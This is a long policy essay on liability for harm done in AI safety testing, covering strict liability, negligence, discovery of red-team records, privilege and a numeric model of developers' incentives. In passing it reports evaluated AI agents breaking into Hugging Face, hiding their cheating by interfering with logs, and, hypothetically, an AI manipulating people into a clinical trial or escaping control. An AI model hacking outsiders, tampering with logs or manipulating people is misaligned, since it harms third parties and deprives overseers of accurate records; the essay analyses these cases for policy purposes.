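The clearest evidence of a chilling effect comes from medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its product. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Fearing similar lawsuits, a growing number of other suppliers of implant materials withdrew from the market. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) compared American patent applications for implants and other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, before and after the bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose failures had prompted the lawsuits. Patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. American companies also cut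 back on patenting implants relative to foreign companies, which had better access to foreign suppliers, so the loss of materials explains the fall better than a general loss of demand for implants.

Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from fewer injuries. DuPont's own patenting did not decline, because implants were a small part of its business. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo mention AI as another field where liability could reduce innovation, because the harms are hard to predict and many of the innovators are small companies that might go bankrupt.

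An AI evaluator needs access to a developer's model and often rents computers from a cloud company. If the evaluator went bankrupt after an accident, victims might seek compensation from the developer or the cloud company. A cloud company that earns little from risky tests could respond by banning them, which would stop careful evaluators along with careless ones.

Lawsuits against manufacturers themselves seem to have a milder effect. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. During a major lawsuit, which lasted about seven years on average, the defendant was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device in the same category. The effect did not spread to other categories, and applications recovered soon after the case ended. Patenting did not slow, and the devices introduced during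 and after the litigation were safer. An earlier study by the same economists found that patenting of medical devices fell in states that had reduced doctors' liability for malpractice.

All these figures are imperfect proxies for safety testing. A company can make its tests less realistic without filing fewer patents, and discovering that a model behaves recklessly will seldom lead to a patent. Viscusi and Moore also studied payments for injuries from products, which a company can reduce by doing more research, whereas a developer that pays for accidents in its tests may reduce its payments by testing less. Their 15% figure is therefore better evidence about liability for harm in deployment than for harm in testing.

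### The developers' own interest

The companies that would gain most from this argument are the ones whose agents broke into other people's computers. *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that frontier developers were asking for liability shields, and said they should instead be "liable for what they build and generate". Businesses have also exaggerated this danger before. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, once suggested that fear of product liability could in theory lead to a point where "all production ceases".

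This argument is self-interested but could still be correct. It is more persuasive for small evaluators and academic researchers than for the largest developers, because they are the least able to survive a large claim and earn little from a model's success. Limited relief could resemble the law that Congress passed for implants, which protected the companies that supplied materials but left those that designed and made the implants liable.

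If a test benefits the public, that is a reason for the public to pay part of its cost, but it doesn't justify full immunity for developers. Immunity would leave the whole loss with the outsider whose computer the agent happened to reach.

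## The case that developers should pay for all the harm their tests do

Supporters of strict liability think it is only fair that a developer pays for the harm its tests do, however careful it was. The developer chose the test, decided how to run it and expects to gain from it, while an outsider whose computer the test damages had no say in it and will get no share of the profit if the model succeeds. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired a hearing on rogue AI agents on September 30, 2026, summed up the idea as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

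English judges reached a similar conclusion in *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868). Water from John Rylands's reservoir burst through an abandoned mine shaft and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mines. Rylands was not at fault, but the House of Lords made him pay, because anyone who keeps something likely to do harm if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Deven Desai, a professor of business law, suggests in The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) that lawyers could use this principle against a company that loses control of an AI meant to stay in a sandbox. The case for making a developer pay seems stronger still when it connects an agent to the internet on purpose, since it has then chosen to expose outsiders to the risk.

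Everyone benefits from safer AI, including outsiders harmed in testing, but if developers didn't pay for that harm, only the people whose systems the agent happened to reach would.

### Accidents that remain after reasonable care

The standard economic argument for strict liability leaves fairness out. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) judged each rule by the benefits people get from their activities, minus accident losses and the cost of preventing accidents. He began with accidents between strangers in which only the injurer can affect the risk. Under negligence, a careful injurer pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it expands the activity until one more unit would bring it no further benefit. Society would be better off if the injurer stopped earlier, when the benefit of one more unit only just covers its expected harm. Under strict liability, the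 injurer pays for that harm, so it stops there.

Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example of a driver who takes care that costs $50 a trip but still imposes $70 of expected harm on other people each time. The driver makes every trip worth more than $50 under negligence, but only those worth more than $120 under strict liability. Negligence therefore encourages trips worth between $50 and $120, which do more harm than good.

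A developer choosing between a sealed and a connected test is in much the same position. The connected test described earlier leaves $50,000 of expected damage after every reasonable precaution. Suppose a sealed version costs the same to run and endangers nobody. Under negligence, a careful developer would choose the connected test if it expected to learn even slightly more that way. Under strict liability, it would choose the connected test only if it valued the extra information at $50,000 or more.

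The size of a test also matters. Chris Painter, METR's president, told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach, and that about 700 of them helped compromise the platform. A jury would struggle to say whether 10,000 was too many. Under strict liability, OpenAI would have to make that judgment itself, weighing what the last few thousand agents might reveal against the damage they might do.

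Strict liability looks less perfect for accidents that victims can help to prevent, which Shavell also considered. He proved that no rule based on the harm and on each side's care can give both sides the right incentives, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. Strict liability gives victims too little reason to limit their own exposure, even if careless victims cannot recover. This matters somewhat for AI tests, because the agents got into Hugging Face partly through flaws in its own systems. In his later article, Shavell argues that victims' incentives usually matter less, because people try to avoid physical injury regardless of the law. He concedes that this argument fails when only property is at risk, as it was in the 2026 break-ins. A better answer for AI tests is that companies already have to defend their computers against criminals who will never compensate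 them.

### What a court needs to know

Negligence also requires courts to decide how much care was reasonable, and Shavell thinks they often cannot. A court may misjudge what a precaution costs or achieves, or how much care the defendant took. It may also overlook some kinds of precaution. In Shavell's example, a construction firm with an old crane might buy a safer one under strict liability, because it pays for any accident. Under negligence, it might keep the old one, knowing that a victim would find it hard to prove that a new crane was needed. A court applying strict liability needs to know only how much harm occurred and who caused it. Shavell quotes Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1881 that it may be safest "to throw the risk upon the person who decides what precautions shall be taken".

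Courts will find it harder to judge whether a developer took enough care with a new kind of AI test than whether a crane was operated carefully. Judges have no experience of how closely staff should watch thousands of agents, and some of the most important precautions may be invisible to outsiders. If OpenAI had not published what it found about its training rewards, a plaintiff's lawyer might never have thought to ask about them. Under strict liability, a developer gains from fixing such a fault even if nobody else would have discovered it. Keith Porcaro, whose essay in Tech Policy Press compared AI with dynamite, adds that under a negligence rule judges and juries might have to decipher cutting-edge research. He applies his proposal to testing as well as use.

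The economist Mario Rizzo was more pessimistic about courts than Shavell. According to a summary in *The Economics of Strict Liability*, he argued in 1980 that tort law cannot achieve efficiency, partly because technology keeps changing, and that strict liability is therefore preferable.

Uncertainty about the standard of care can also make developers too cautious. Under negligence, a jury's view of one precaution can decide whether a company pays for none of the harm or all of it. Shavell notes that the prospect of juries making mistakes can lead companies to take excessive care. A lawyer who cannot predict whether a jury would approve of the monitoring in a connected test may advise against running it. So negligence can also discourage testing, and strict liability would not obviously discourage it more.

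Shavell leaves aside the problem of proving who caused the harm. This is usually easy when the developer has kept good logs, but Painter testified that OpenAI's agents spent days trying to hide their cheating, including by interfering with logs. If agents get better at hiding what they do, victims may struggle to prove causation, which they must do even under strict liability.

The common-usage rule could also lead American courts to stop treating AI tests as abnormally dangerous once many companies run them. Shavell considers the rule a mistake, because whether a blasting company's safety training is worth its cost does not depend on how many other companies use explosives, and a dangerous activity does more total damage when it is common. He found no other country with such a rule, and he traces it to the advisers who drafted the First Restatement in 1938. But changing it would take new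 court decisions or legislation. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are generally unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026).

### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil would apply strict liability to frontier AI and add punitive damages for near misses. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he argues that following best practice is not enough when nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. A developer that pays only when it falls short of best practice has little reason to hold back a model that best practice cannot make safe.

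Ordinary damages may not deter the largest accidents, however, because a company that an accident has already bankrupted loses nothing more if the accident gets worse, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no working courts. Weil would therefore have courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI running a clinical trial cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. A more patient system with the same fault might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control. Weil would make those responsible pay for the injuries and also for having risked that larger disaster.

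How much this can deter depends on how common near misses are. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 for every catastrophe, punitive damages can account for a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the largest insurable loss. If that loss were $10 billion, the catastrophe could be as large as $10 trillion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit would be $100 billion.

Weil writes about the decision to "train or deploy" a system, which is broad enough to include testing before release, but his examples concern systems in use. After the summer's break-ins, Weil returned to the subject in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026).

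Weil's reasoning applies easily to compensating outsiders for damage done in a test, but less easily to punitive damages. The Hugging Face breach looks like the kind of near miss he has in mind. Yet a test can also prevent a catastrophe by showing the developer that it should not release the model. If courts set the penalty by how alarming the model's behavior was, developers would pay most for the live trials they learned most from. It would make more sense to base the penalty on the danger the test itself created, such as how far the agents could have spread before anyone stopped them. A developer that found the same fault in a sealed test and harmed nobody would pay nothing, which counts in the proposal's favor.

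### Ohm's testimony

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, recommended a narrower form of strict liability at the September hearing. He wanted AI developers and deployers to be strictly liable for serious physical injuries or deaths tied to an AI cyber incident (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Liu reports that Ohm also included damage to critical infrastructure. For other losses, Ohm suggested that Congress let consumers sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, when an agent carries out a cyberattack. He told the senators that existing negligence law could adapt to AI, but that hacking laws can be hard to apply because they often require proof of human intent (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

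Ohm had tests in mind, since he used the Hugging Face breach as his example and said that developing agents, as well as deploying them, exposes gaps in the law. But the agents injured nobody, so Hugging Face would probably gain nothing from his strict liability rule unless its servers counted as critical infrastructure. It might not be able to use the new right to sue either, if Congress limited that right to consumers. Even Hawley's own planned bill would make developers liable only for reckless design, which is far from "if you break it, you pay for it".

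An earlier proposal fits the 2026 break-ins better. Arnold (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, asked the Senate to create strict liability for harm from a model's self-directed behavior, such as pursuing its own goals or copying itself out of its developer's control. He did not limit this liability to physical injury. He also wanted a legal duty to test for such behavior, so that developers could not escape liability by skipping the test. They could still run a weaker test, however. Arnold would also restrict contracts that let a wealthy developer pass its liability to a smaller company, which matters when an outside evaluator runs the test.

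### Subsidies instead of immunity

In defense of strict liability, Weil argues that it slows developers down only when the damages they expect to pay start to rival the benefits, which is when society should want them to be cautious. Nobody should run a test that is likely to do more damage than its findings are worth to everyone.

The harder case is a test that is worth its full cost to the public but not to the developer. In the earlier example, the developer would lose $20,000 by running a connected test whose findings were worth far more than that to other people. The developer would run the test if it had immunity or received a grant of slightly more than $20,000, but an injured outsider would be compensated only under the grant. A negligence rule would have the same effect as immunity if the developer were careful.

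Immunity is also a subsidy, but a badly designed one. It is worth as much to the developer as the damage they would otherwise expect to pay for, so a test with $500,000 of expected damage gets ten times the subsidy of one with $50,000, even if nobody learns anything from it. Immunity also removes a reason to take care. A public funder can instead choose tests for their likely findings and require the developer to publish the results, while strict liability keeps the developer careful. Taxpayers then share the cost, rather than the few companies an agent happened to harm.

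This answer works only if somebody pays the subsidy. Without it, charging the developer for all the harm while leaving it with only part of the benefit can make the public worse off than a negligence rule would. Weil accepts that liability cannot solve this problem. He calls alignment and safety research a public good, in which most developers will probably invest too little even if they expect to pay for the harm their systems do, and he suggests prizes, government subsidies and philanthropy. But a legislature could adopt strict liability and never fund the prizes, and then the critics would be right about the test in the example. A funder would also have to guess what a test will reveal before anyone runs it, which may be as hard as judging reasonable care.

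### Losses that developers cannot pay

Even strict liability cannot fully deter a company that is too poor to pay for all the harm it might do. Suppose a small evaluator with $2 million runs a test with a 1% chance of doing $5 million of damage. The expected damage is $50,000, but the evaluator expects to pay only $20,000, because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest. It would therefore run a test worth only $30,000 to it, and after an accident the victims would be $3 million short. Fear of bankruptcy might make its owners more cautious than this calculation implies, but it would not compensate the victims if an accident happened.

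Porcaro's answer would be to let victims also claim the full amount from the company hosting the model. This would help victims, but the history of medical implants suggests that hosts might then refuse to take part in risky tests. Another answer is to require insurance. Weil and Arnold (2025) warn in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause unless they are also liable. Weil opposes a liability cap like the one Congress gave the nuclear industry in 1957, because a company has no financial reason to prevent losses above the cap.

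The case for liability alone is weak for the largest losses. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compared liability with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Developers know far more about their tests than regulators do, which favors liability. A post by the Institute for Law & AI adds that liability can work even when people disagree about how likely the risks are, because a developer convinced that its test is safe can go ahead and will pay if it is wrong. But a developer that could not pay for the worst outcome has too little reason to prevent it, and some victims will never sue because they never learn of the break-in. Both points favor regulation. Weil himself says that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to consider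 approving AI systems in advance, much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs.

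## The case that developers fear what tests reveal more than what they damage

Most adversarial tests damage nothing, but a developer may still fear them because they leave a record of what it knew. Suppose a red team finds, in a sealed environment, that an agent will sometimes steal login credentials to finish a task. The developer fixes part of the problem and releases the model. A year later, the agent breaks into a hospital's computers. The hospital's lawyers obtain a report, written by the developer's own staff, that describes the fault and would not exist if the developer had skipped the test.

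If fear of what tests reveal is the main deterrent, protecting developers from liability for harm done in testing would do little to encourage candid tests. Developers would still worry that plaintiffs could use the results in lawsuits over harm done in deployment.

### From a test report to punitive damages

In an American civil case, each side must give the other the relevant documents it holds, a process called discovery. These normally include test reports and the testers' messages to each other. An opponent can search them for proof that the developer knew about a flaw and did too little about it. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke observe in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* that good red-teaming leaves "a considerable paper trail", which gives companies a reason not to write things down.

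In a negligence case, proof that a developer knew of a danger defeats the argument that nobody could have foreseen the harm. It can also support punitive damages, which a defendant pays as punishment on top of compensation. These normally require something worse than carelessness. California law requires malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can mean consciously disregarding other people's safety. Conscious disregard is hard to prove if the developer didn't know of the danger.

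At a trial in Los Angeles in March 2026, a 20-year-old woman blamed Instagram and YouTube for damaging her mental health as a child, and her lawyers showed the jury internal documents in which Meta's executives discussed attracting and keeping young users, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Fortune reported that the jurors found malice, which allowed them to consider punitive damages. They awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, of which Meta owed $2.1 million (Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026)).

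A finding can also hurt a developer without a lawsuit, if the developer has to report it or a regulator responds with new demands. Wagner (2004), a law professor at the University of Texas, complained that environmental laws often fail to make companies assess the harm they do and then impose additional regulation on those that assess it anyway.

Test records can also help a defendant. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, advises companies to document their risk controls, because jurors may see an AI's unexpected conduct as a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. A report that identifies a fault, followed by proof that engineers fixed it, is good evidence of care. A report is dangerous to the developer when it describes a fault that the developer could not fix or chose not to fix, and AI developers have many such reports. A plaintiff could, for example,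 show a jury how often Anthropic's newer models still took severely harmful actions in its simulated exercises.

### Why strict liability makes knowledge matter less

Under strict liability, a victim can win compensation without proving what the developer knew, so a report that proves knowledge doesn't strengthen the claim for compensation. Strict liability also gives the developer a reason to want the information. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, concluded that it leads injurers to learn as much about their risks as society would want.

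Suppose, for example, that there is a 10% chance that a model has a fault that would do $1 million of damage after release. Safeguards that would prevent the damage cost $200,000, and a $10,000 test would show for certain whether the model has the fault. Without the test, the expected damage is $100,000, so the safeguards are not worth buying. With the test, the developer pays $10,000 and has a 10% chance of needing the safeguards, for an expected total of $30,000. A strictly liable developer will run the test, because otherwise it expects to pay $100,000.

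Under negligence, a developer's incentive to test depends on what the court considers. If the court considers only what the developer knew, a developer that skipped the test acted reasonably in not buying the safeguards and pays nothing. Testing would cost it $30,000 on average, so it prefers not to know. If the court also asks whether a careful developer would have run the test, skipping it counts as negligence, and the developer again has a reason to test. Courts can ask this, but they may find it hard to say which of the many possible tests of an AI model a careful developer would have run.

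Even under strict liability, punitive damages give developers a reason to fear what their tests reveal. A plaintiff who can win compensation without proving fault may still want the test reports to prove conscious disregard. Weil's proposal to add damages for near misses could have a similar effect, since a developer's own tests would often be the best evidence of how much worse an accident could have been. Public authorities can also rely on what a developer knew, as California does in its complaint against OpenAI.

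### Wagner's manufacturers

Strict liability still requires proof that the defendant caused the harm, and sometimes only the defendant's research can supply it. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that this gives chemical manufacturers a reason not to study their products. A person who develops cancer decades after exposure must produce research showing that the chemical can cause it. Victims can rarely afford such studies, and government laboratories test few chemicals. A manufacturer that does no research can therefore usually avoid liability, while one that looks for long-term dangers may produce the evidence that ruins it. Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce, and blamed liability rules for part of the gap.

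Some courts excuse manufacturers whose testing matched the best scientific knowledge of the time, but Wagner thought this defense was too unreliable to change how manufacturers behave. Plaintiffs can often choose a court that does not recognize it, and a jury may decide that a good testing program fell slightly short.

Wagner criticized Shavell's result for assuming that plaintiffs could get their evidence elsewhere. In the example above, if victims could prove causation in only one case in ten, a strictly liable developer that skipped the test would expect to pay $10,000. Testing and installing any safeguards the model needed would cost $30,000, so the developer would again choose not to test.

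How far this argument applies to AI depends on the harm. Wagner limited it to latent harms and accepted that it may fail where an injury appears immediately or has an obvious cause. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face is much closer to those exceptions, because tracing it took no laboratory study. A chatbot's effect on children's development is more like a chemical's, because harm may appear slowly and have several possible causes, and the company holds most of the data. Wagner's argument therefore better explains why a developer might avoid studying its users than why it might avoid testing an agent's hacking.

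### Meta's research on young users

The best-documented recent dispute of this kind is about Meta's research on teenagers. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that Meta could not withhold four documents from the District of Columbia, which was suing the company. The documents dated from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced related lawsuits. According to the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, researchers had passed on advice from Meta's lawyers to remove parts of their work showing that the company knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. Another document concerned the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the litigation risk.

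Communications between a company and its lawyers are usually privileged, so opponents cannot obtain them. Williams applied an exception for advice that furthers a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. Williams found only probable cause and did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", as Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reported.

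In January 2026, two California courts considered the same documents and refused to apply the exception. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supported Meta, reports that the federal court found that versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. The state court held that lawyers may advise confidentially on the direction of future research and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. In July, the D.C. Court of Appeals declined to overturn Williams's ruling, holding only that it was not a clear and indisputable error (U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026)).

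Applied to safety testing, the California state court's distinction means that a company that destroys an alarming study can get into serious trouble, but one that follows its lawyers' advice never to start the study may be within its rights. Outsiders will probably not learn of that advice. Anyone who fears the evidence therefore has a reason to intervene while researchers are still choosing their questions.

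Juries have also shown how costly the evidence can be. In March 2026, New Mexico jurors imposed $375 million in penalties after finding that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation. A judge added $567 million in August (Ortutay and Yu, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026). Meta said it would appeal. Later that month, it agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms* reports that jurors in the two March trials reviewed surveys of unwanted sexual advances toward teenagers and a study, later halted by Meta, which suggested that using Facebook less reduced depression and anxiety.

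These juries may have punished Meta for contradicting its research in public, not simply for doing it. *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026) reports that Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, said the internal findings seemed to contradict the company's public account of itself. Tech Policy Press explains that for some of the New Mexico claims, the state had to show only that Meta had misled the public, not that any particular child had been harmed. Meta could have reduced the risk of such claims by describing its findings honestly, but a company can also reduce it by having no findings, and a cautious lawyer might prefer that.

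Boland said that Meta's research teams no longer seemed to have the freedom they once had. Liability is only one possible reason. A Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should not publish its user research because a famous leak had shown that people would misrepresent it (Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). Changing liability law would not remove that fear of bad publicity.

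In *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, the journalist Olson (2026) expects AI companies' records of testing and internal warnings to influence judges and juries. However, $25 billion of the $42 billion is a penalty for misleading users about privacy. Meta is contesting that penalty, and legal experts expect an appeal court to reduce it.

What AI developers did in 2026 only partly fits this view. Anthropic searched its old test runs for break-ins and published the results, which a company driven by fear of evidence would not have done. Google's delay in disclosing its incidents fits the view better.

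### Red-teaming through lawyers

A developer that wants to learn from its tests without creating evidence that could be used against it can try to make them privileged. Eichen and colleagues think privilege would probably cover red-teaming if lawyers directed it in order to give legal advice, although no court had ruled on the question when they wrote. They recommend separating legal tests from business tests and giving them to different teams. They follow the example of the retailer Target, which ran one investigation for business purposes and another for its outside lawyers after a data breach, and the court protected the lawyers' investigation from disclosure.

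This arrangement has drawbacks for safety. To preserve the privilege, Eichen and colleagues advise companies to show the results to as few employees as possible and to share at most a brief summary outside the company. Giving part of a report to a regulator may forfeit protection for related documents as well. An engineer working on a similar model, or a rival developer whose model has the same fault, might then never hear about it.

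Privilege also protects less than it appears to. Courts do not protect routine business testing just because a lawyer was involved. "You can't get privileged just by copying attorneys on emails," the security consultant Kip Boyle told TechTarget. Tests for copyright infringement or illegal discrimination have an obvious legal purpose, but a general test of what an agent can do may not. After the lawsuits over Hugging Face, a developer could argue that testing whether an agent will escape has a legal purpose too, but a judge might answer that any competent developer would run that test anyway. Privilege covers communications but not the facts in them, so opposing lawyers can still question employees under oath about a fault, even if the employees learned of it only from a privileged report.

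Nobody seems to have measured how often companies run AI red-teaming this way. DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) describes the law firm's tests of several AI tools for very large companies, including a shopping assistant and chatbots for patients and physicians. The firm says it involves lawyers because engineers often cannot foresee legal problems, so the growth of testing by lawyers does not prove that companies are hiding the results.

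### What happened with environmental self-audits

American factory owners faced the same problem decades earlier. A company that audits its own pollution may find violations that regulators would have missed, and then has to worry that regulators will use the audit against it. Some states made audits privileged or gave companies immunity for violations they disclosed. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed those laws, partly because they kept information from the public. In 1995 it offered leniency in exchange for disclosure.

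Under the agency's audit policy, a company that finds a violation through a systematic audit, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid the whole gravity-based penalty, the part of a fine that reflects the seriousness of the violation. If the company meets the other conditions but found the violation by chance, that penalty falls by 75%. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the law. Companies at first had 10 days to report, and a later revision extended this to 21, according to FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin*.

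A few thousand companies have reported themselves, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. But Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big field, small potatoes*, compared these cases with violations that the agency had found through its usual enforcement, and concluded that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor. Companies were more likely to report paperwork failures than emissions. They may have kept quiet about serious violations, or never looked for them. Some of the difference arises because the policy excludes violations that caused serious actual harm.

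Evidence on whether the policy reduced pollution is mixed. According to a research summary published by the EPA, studies suggest the policy did not improve compliance. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short found that facilities that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution and faced less scrutiny from regulators. The improvement appeared only among facilities with clean records. Companies also chose whether to take part, so some may have been improving already.

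If an AI developer were offered similar terms, it might report many small faults and still avoid looking for the ones that could delay a release. Leniency also has to cover the penalties the developer fears. The EPA can waive its own fines but cannot stop a neighbor from suing, and an AI regulator would have the same problem unless the legislature limited private claims.

### Protecting test records without hiding them

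A full privilege for safety tests would remove much of the fear, but it would disadvantage injured people. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, observed in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) that people harmed by AI often cannot prove that an AI system was responsible, or even recognize that one was involved. Test records can help them do both. A privilege would also help careless developers as much as careful ones, since a company could find a serious fault, release the model anyway and withhold the report from the people the model harmed.

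Existing American law offers a narrower protection. To avoid discouraging repairs, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a plaintiff from proving negligence by showing that the defendant made repairs after the accident. A plaintiff therefore probably couldn't use OpenAI's decision to cut its riskiest tests off from the internet to prove that it had been careless before. But the rule does not cover changes made before the accident, and the plaintiff can mention later repairs for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it. Many courts also refuse to extend the rule to the investigation that led to the repair. The rule gives almost no protection to the red team in the hospital example, which found the fault a year before anyone was hurt.

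A legislature could instead limit what test reports can be used to prove. Plaintiffs could use them to show what caused the harm, but not to obtain punitive damages if the developer had promptly disclosed the fault and taken reasonable steps to fix it. This would work best alongside strict liability, because victims could be compensated without proving that the developer knew of the fault. Under negligence, the same report might be the only proof that the developer was careless, and keeping it from the jury could defeat the claim. Colorado's AI Act, as DLA Piper described it in 2025, took a partly similar approach by giving companies a defense for violations they had discovered through red-teaming and then corrected.

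Governments can also stop developers from skipping tests to remain ignorant of what they would reveal. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing. These providers cannot avoid creating a record, though they still have considerable freedom to decide how thoroughly to test.

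## How liability after release changes the decision to test

A developer deciding how thoroughly to test will compare the cost of each test with the losses it could prevent after release, but it has a financial reason to count only the losses it would have to pay for. If it expects to pay for very little of the harm after release, relieving it of liability for harm done in testing may not persuade it to test. A simple model with invented figures shows when such relief would change the decision.

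### The model

Suppose that a live trial costs a developer *c* to run and does expected harm *h* to outsiders. It has a probability *q* of finding a fault that would cost *f* to fix and would otherwise do harm *H* after release. The developer pays for a share *s* of any deployment harm and a share *t* of any testing harm. Finding and fixing the fault saves it *sH* and costs it *f*, so it will run the test if

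*q*(*sH* − *f*) > *c* + *th*.

For society as a whole it doesn't matter who pays. The test is worth running if

*q*(*H* − *f*) > *c* + *h*.

Suppose a test costs $5 million and does $10 million of expected harm to outsiders. It has a 10% chance of finding a fault that would cost $20 million to fix and would do $500 million of harm after release. The test's expected benefit to society is $48 million (10% of the $480 million saved by fixing the fault). Subtracting the $15 million in cost and expected harm leaves an expected net gain of $33 million.

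A developer that pays for all testing harm (*t* = 1) faces the same $15 million cost, but its benefit depends on *s*. It tests only if 50*s* − 2 > 15, which means it would have to pay for more than 34% of deployment harm. Immunity for testing harm (*t* = 0) lowers the right-hand side to 5 and the threshold to 14%, so immunity changes the decision only if *s* is between 14% and 34%. A developer above that range would test anyway, and one below it would not test even with immunity. If *s* were below 4%, the developer would not fix the fault even if someone pointed it out for free, because the repair would cost more than the damages it avoided.

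Each extra $1 million in the expected cost of testing raises the threshold by two percentage points, because the test prevents an expected $50 million of deployment harm. This makes it easy to compare liability rules with other factors in the decision to test.

### Adding precautions and a legal record

Now suppose the developer can make the test safer by buying containment for $2 million, which cuts the expected harm to outsiders from $10 million to $1 million. A strictly liable developer will buy it because it reduces its expected liability by $9 million. The total cost of the test is then $8 million, and the developer will test once *s* exceeds 20%. An immune developer gains nothing from containment and doesn't buy it, so its threshold stays at 14%.

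Under negligence, if courts regard containment as reasonable care, the developer buys containment to avoid liability for the accident and does not pay for the remaining $1 million of expected harm. Its threshold is 18%. In the first version of the model, most of the difference between strict liability and immunity came from assuming that the developer could not take precautions.

A developer may also fear that a fault it finds in testing will be used against it in court. If discovering the fault creates a legal record that costs the developer $30 million on average, the expected cost of testing increases by $3 million and the strict liability threshold rises from 20% to 26%.

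| Rule for testing harm | Does the developer buy containment? | Share of deployment harm above which it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | No | 14% |
| Negligence | Yes | 18% |
| Strict liability | Yes | 20% |
| Strict liability, with a costly legal record | Yes | 26% |
| Strict liability, no containment available | Not possible | 34% |

Either removing the cost of the record or replacing strict liability with immunity would lower the threshold by six points, but with immunity the developer would stop buying containment.

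Whether immunity benefits society depends on *s*. At 16%, the developer tests only if it is immune, so immunity makes society $33 million better off. At 25%, the developer tests under all three rules if the record costs it nothing. Immunity then makes society $7 million worse off, because the immune developer tests without containment and leaves outsiders to bear $10 million of expected harm. In this model, a legislature that could raise *s* above 20% would have no reason to offer immunity.

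These results assume that a contained test is as likely to find the fault as an uncontained one. If containment reduced the chance from 10% to 7%, the uncontained test would be better for society, with a net gain of $33 million against $25.6 million for the contained test. But a strictly liable developer with an *s* of 30% would choose the contained test, because it would expect to gain $1.1 million from that test and lose $2 million on the uncontained one. It would choose the uncontained test only if *s* rose above about 51%. Strict liability for testing harm can therefore make tests less realistic even when it does not stop them, and liability for deployment harm has to be quite high to prevent this.

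### Reputation, delay and competition

The model also leaves out several costs and benefits unrelated to damages, and some may be larger than the effect of any liability rule.

A developer may lose customers if a released model does harm. Losing $50 million in profits this way would affect its decision as much as raising *s* by ten percentage points. So a developer that expects to pay very little in damages may still have a good reason to test. But an accident during a test can also damage its reputation, and immunity from lawsuits would not prevent that.

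Finding a fault can also delay a release. If fixing it would cost the developer $100 million in lost profits, the expected cost of testing rises by $10 million and the strict liability threshold doubles from 20% to 40%. Much of that lost profit would not be a loss to society, because customers may buy a rival's model instead. But the developer will count all of it, and will expect to lose more if it thinks the first company to reach some level of ability will take most of the market. Weil lists such races among the problems liability might not solve. A developer in a close race may prefer a test that is unlikely to find anything, regardless of who pays for harm done in testing.

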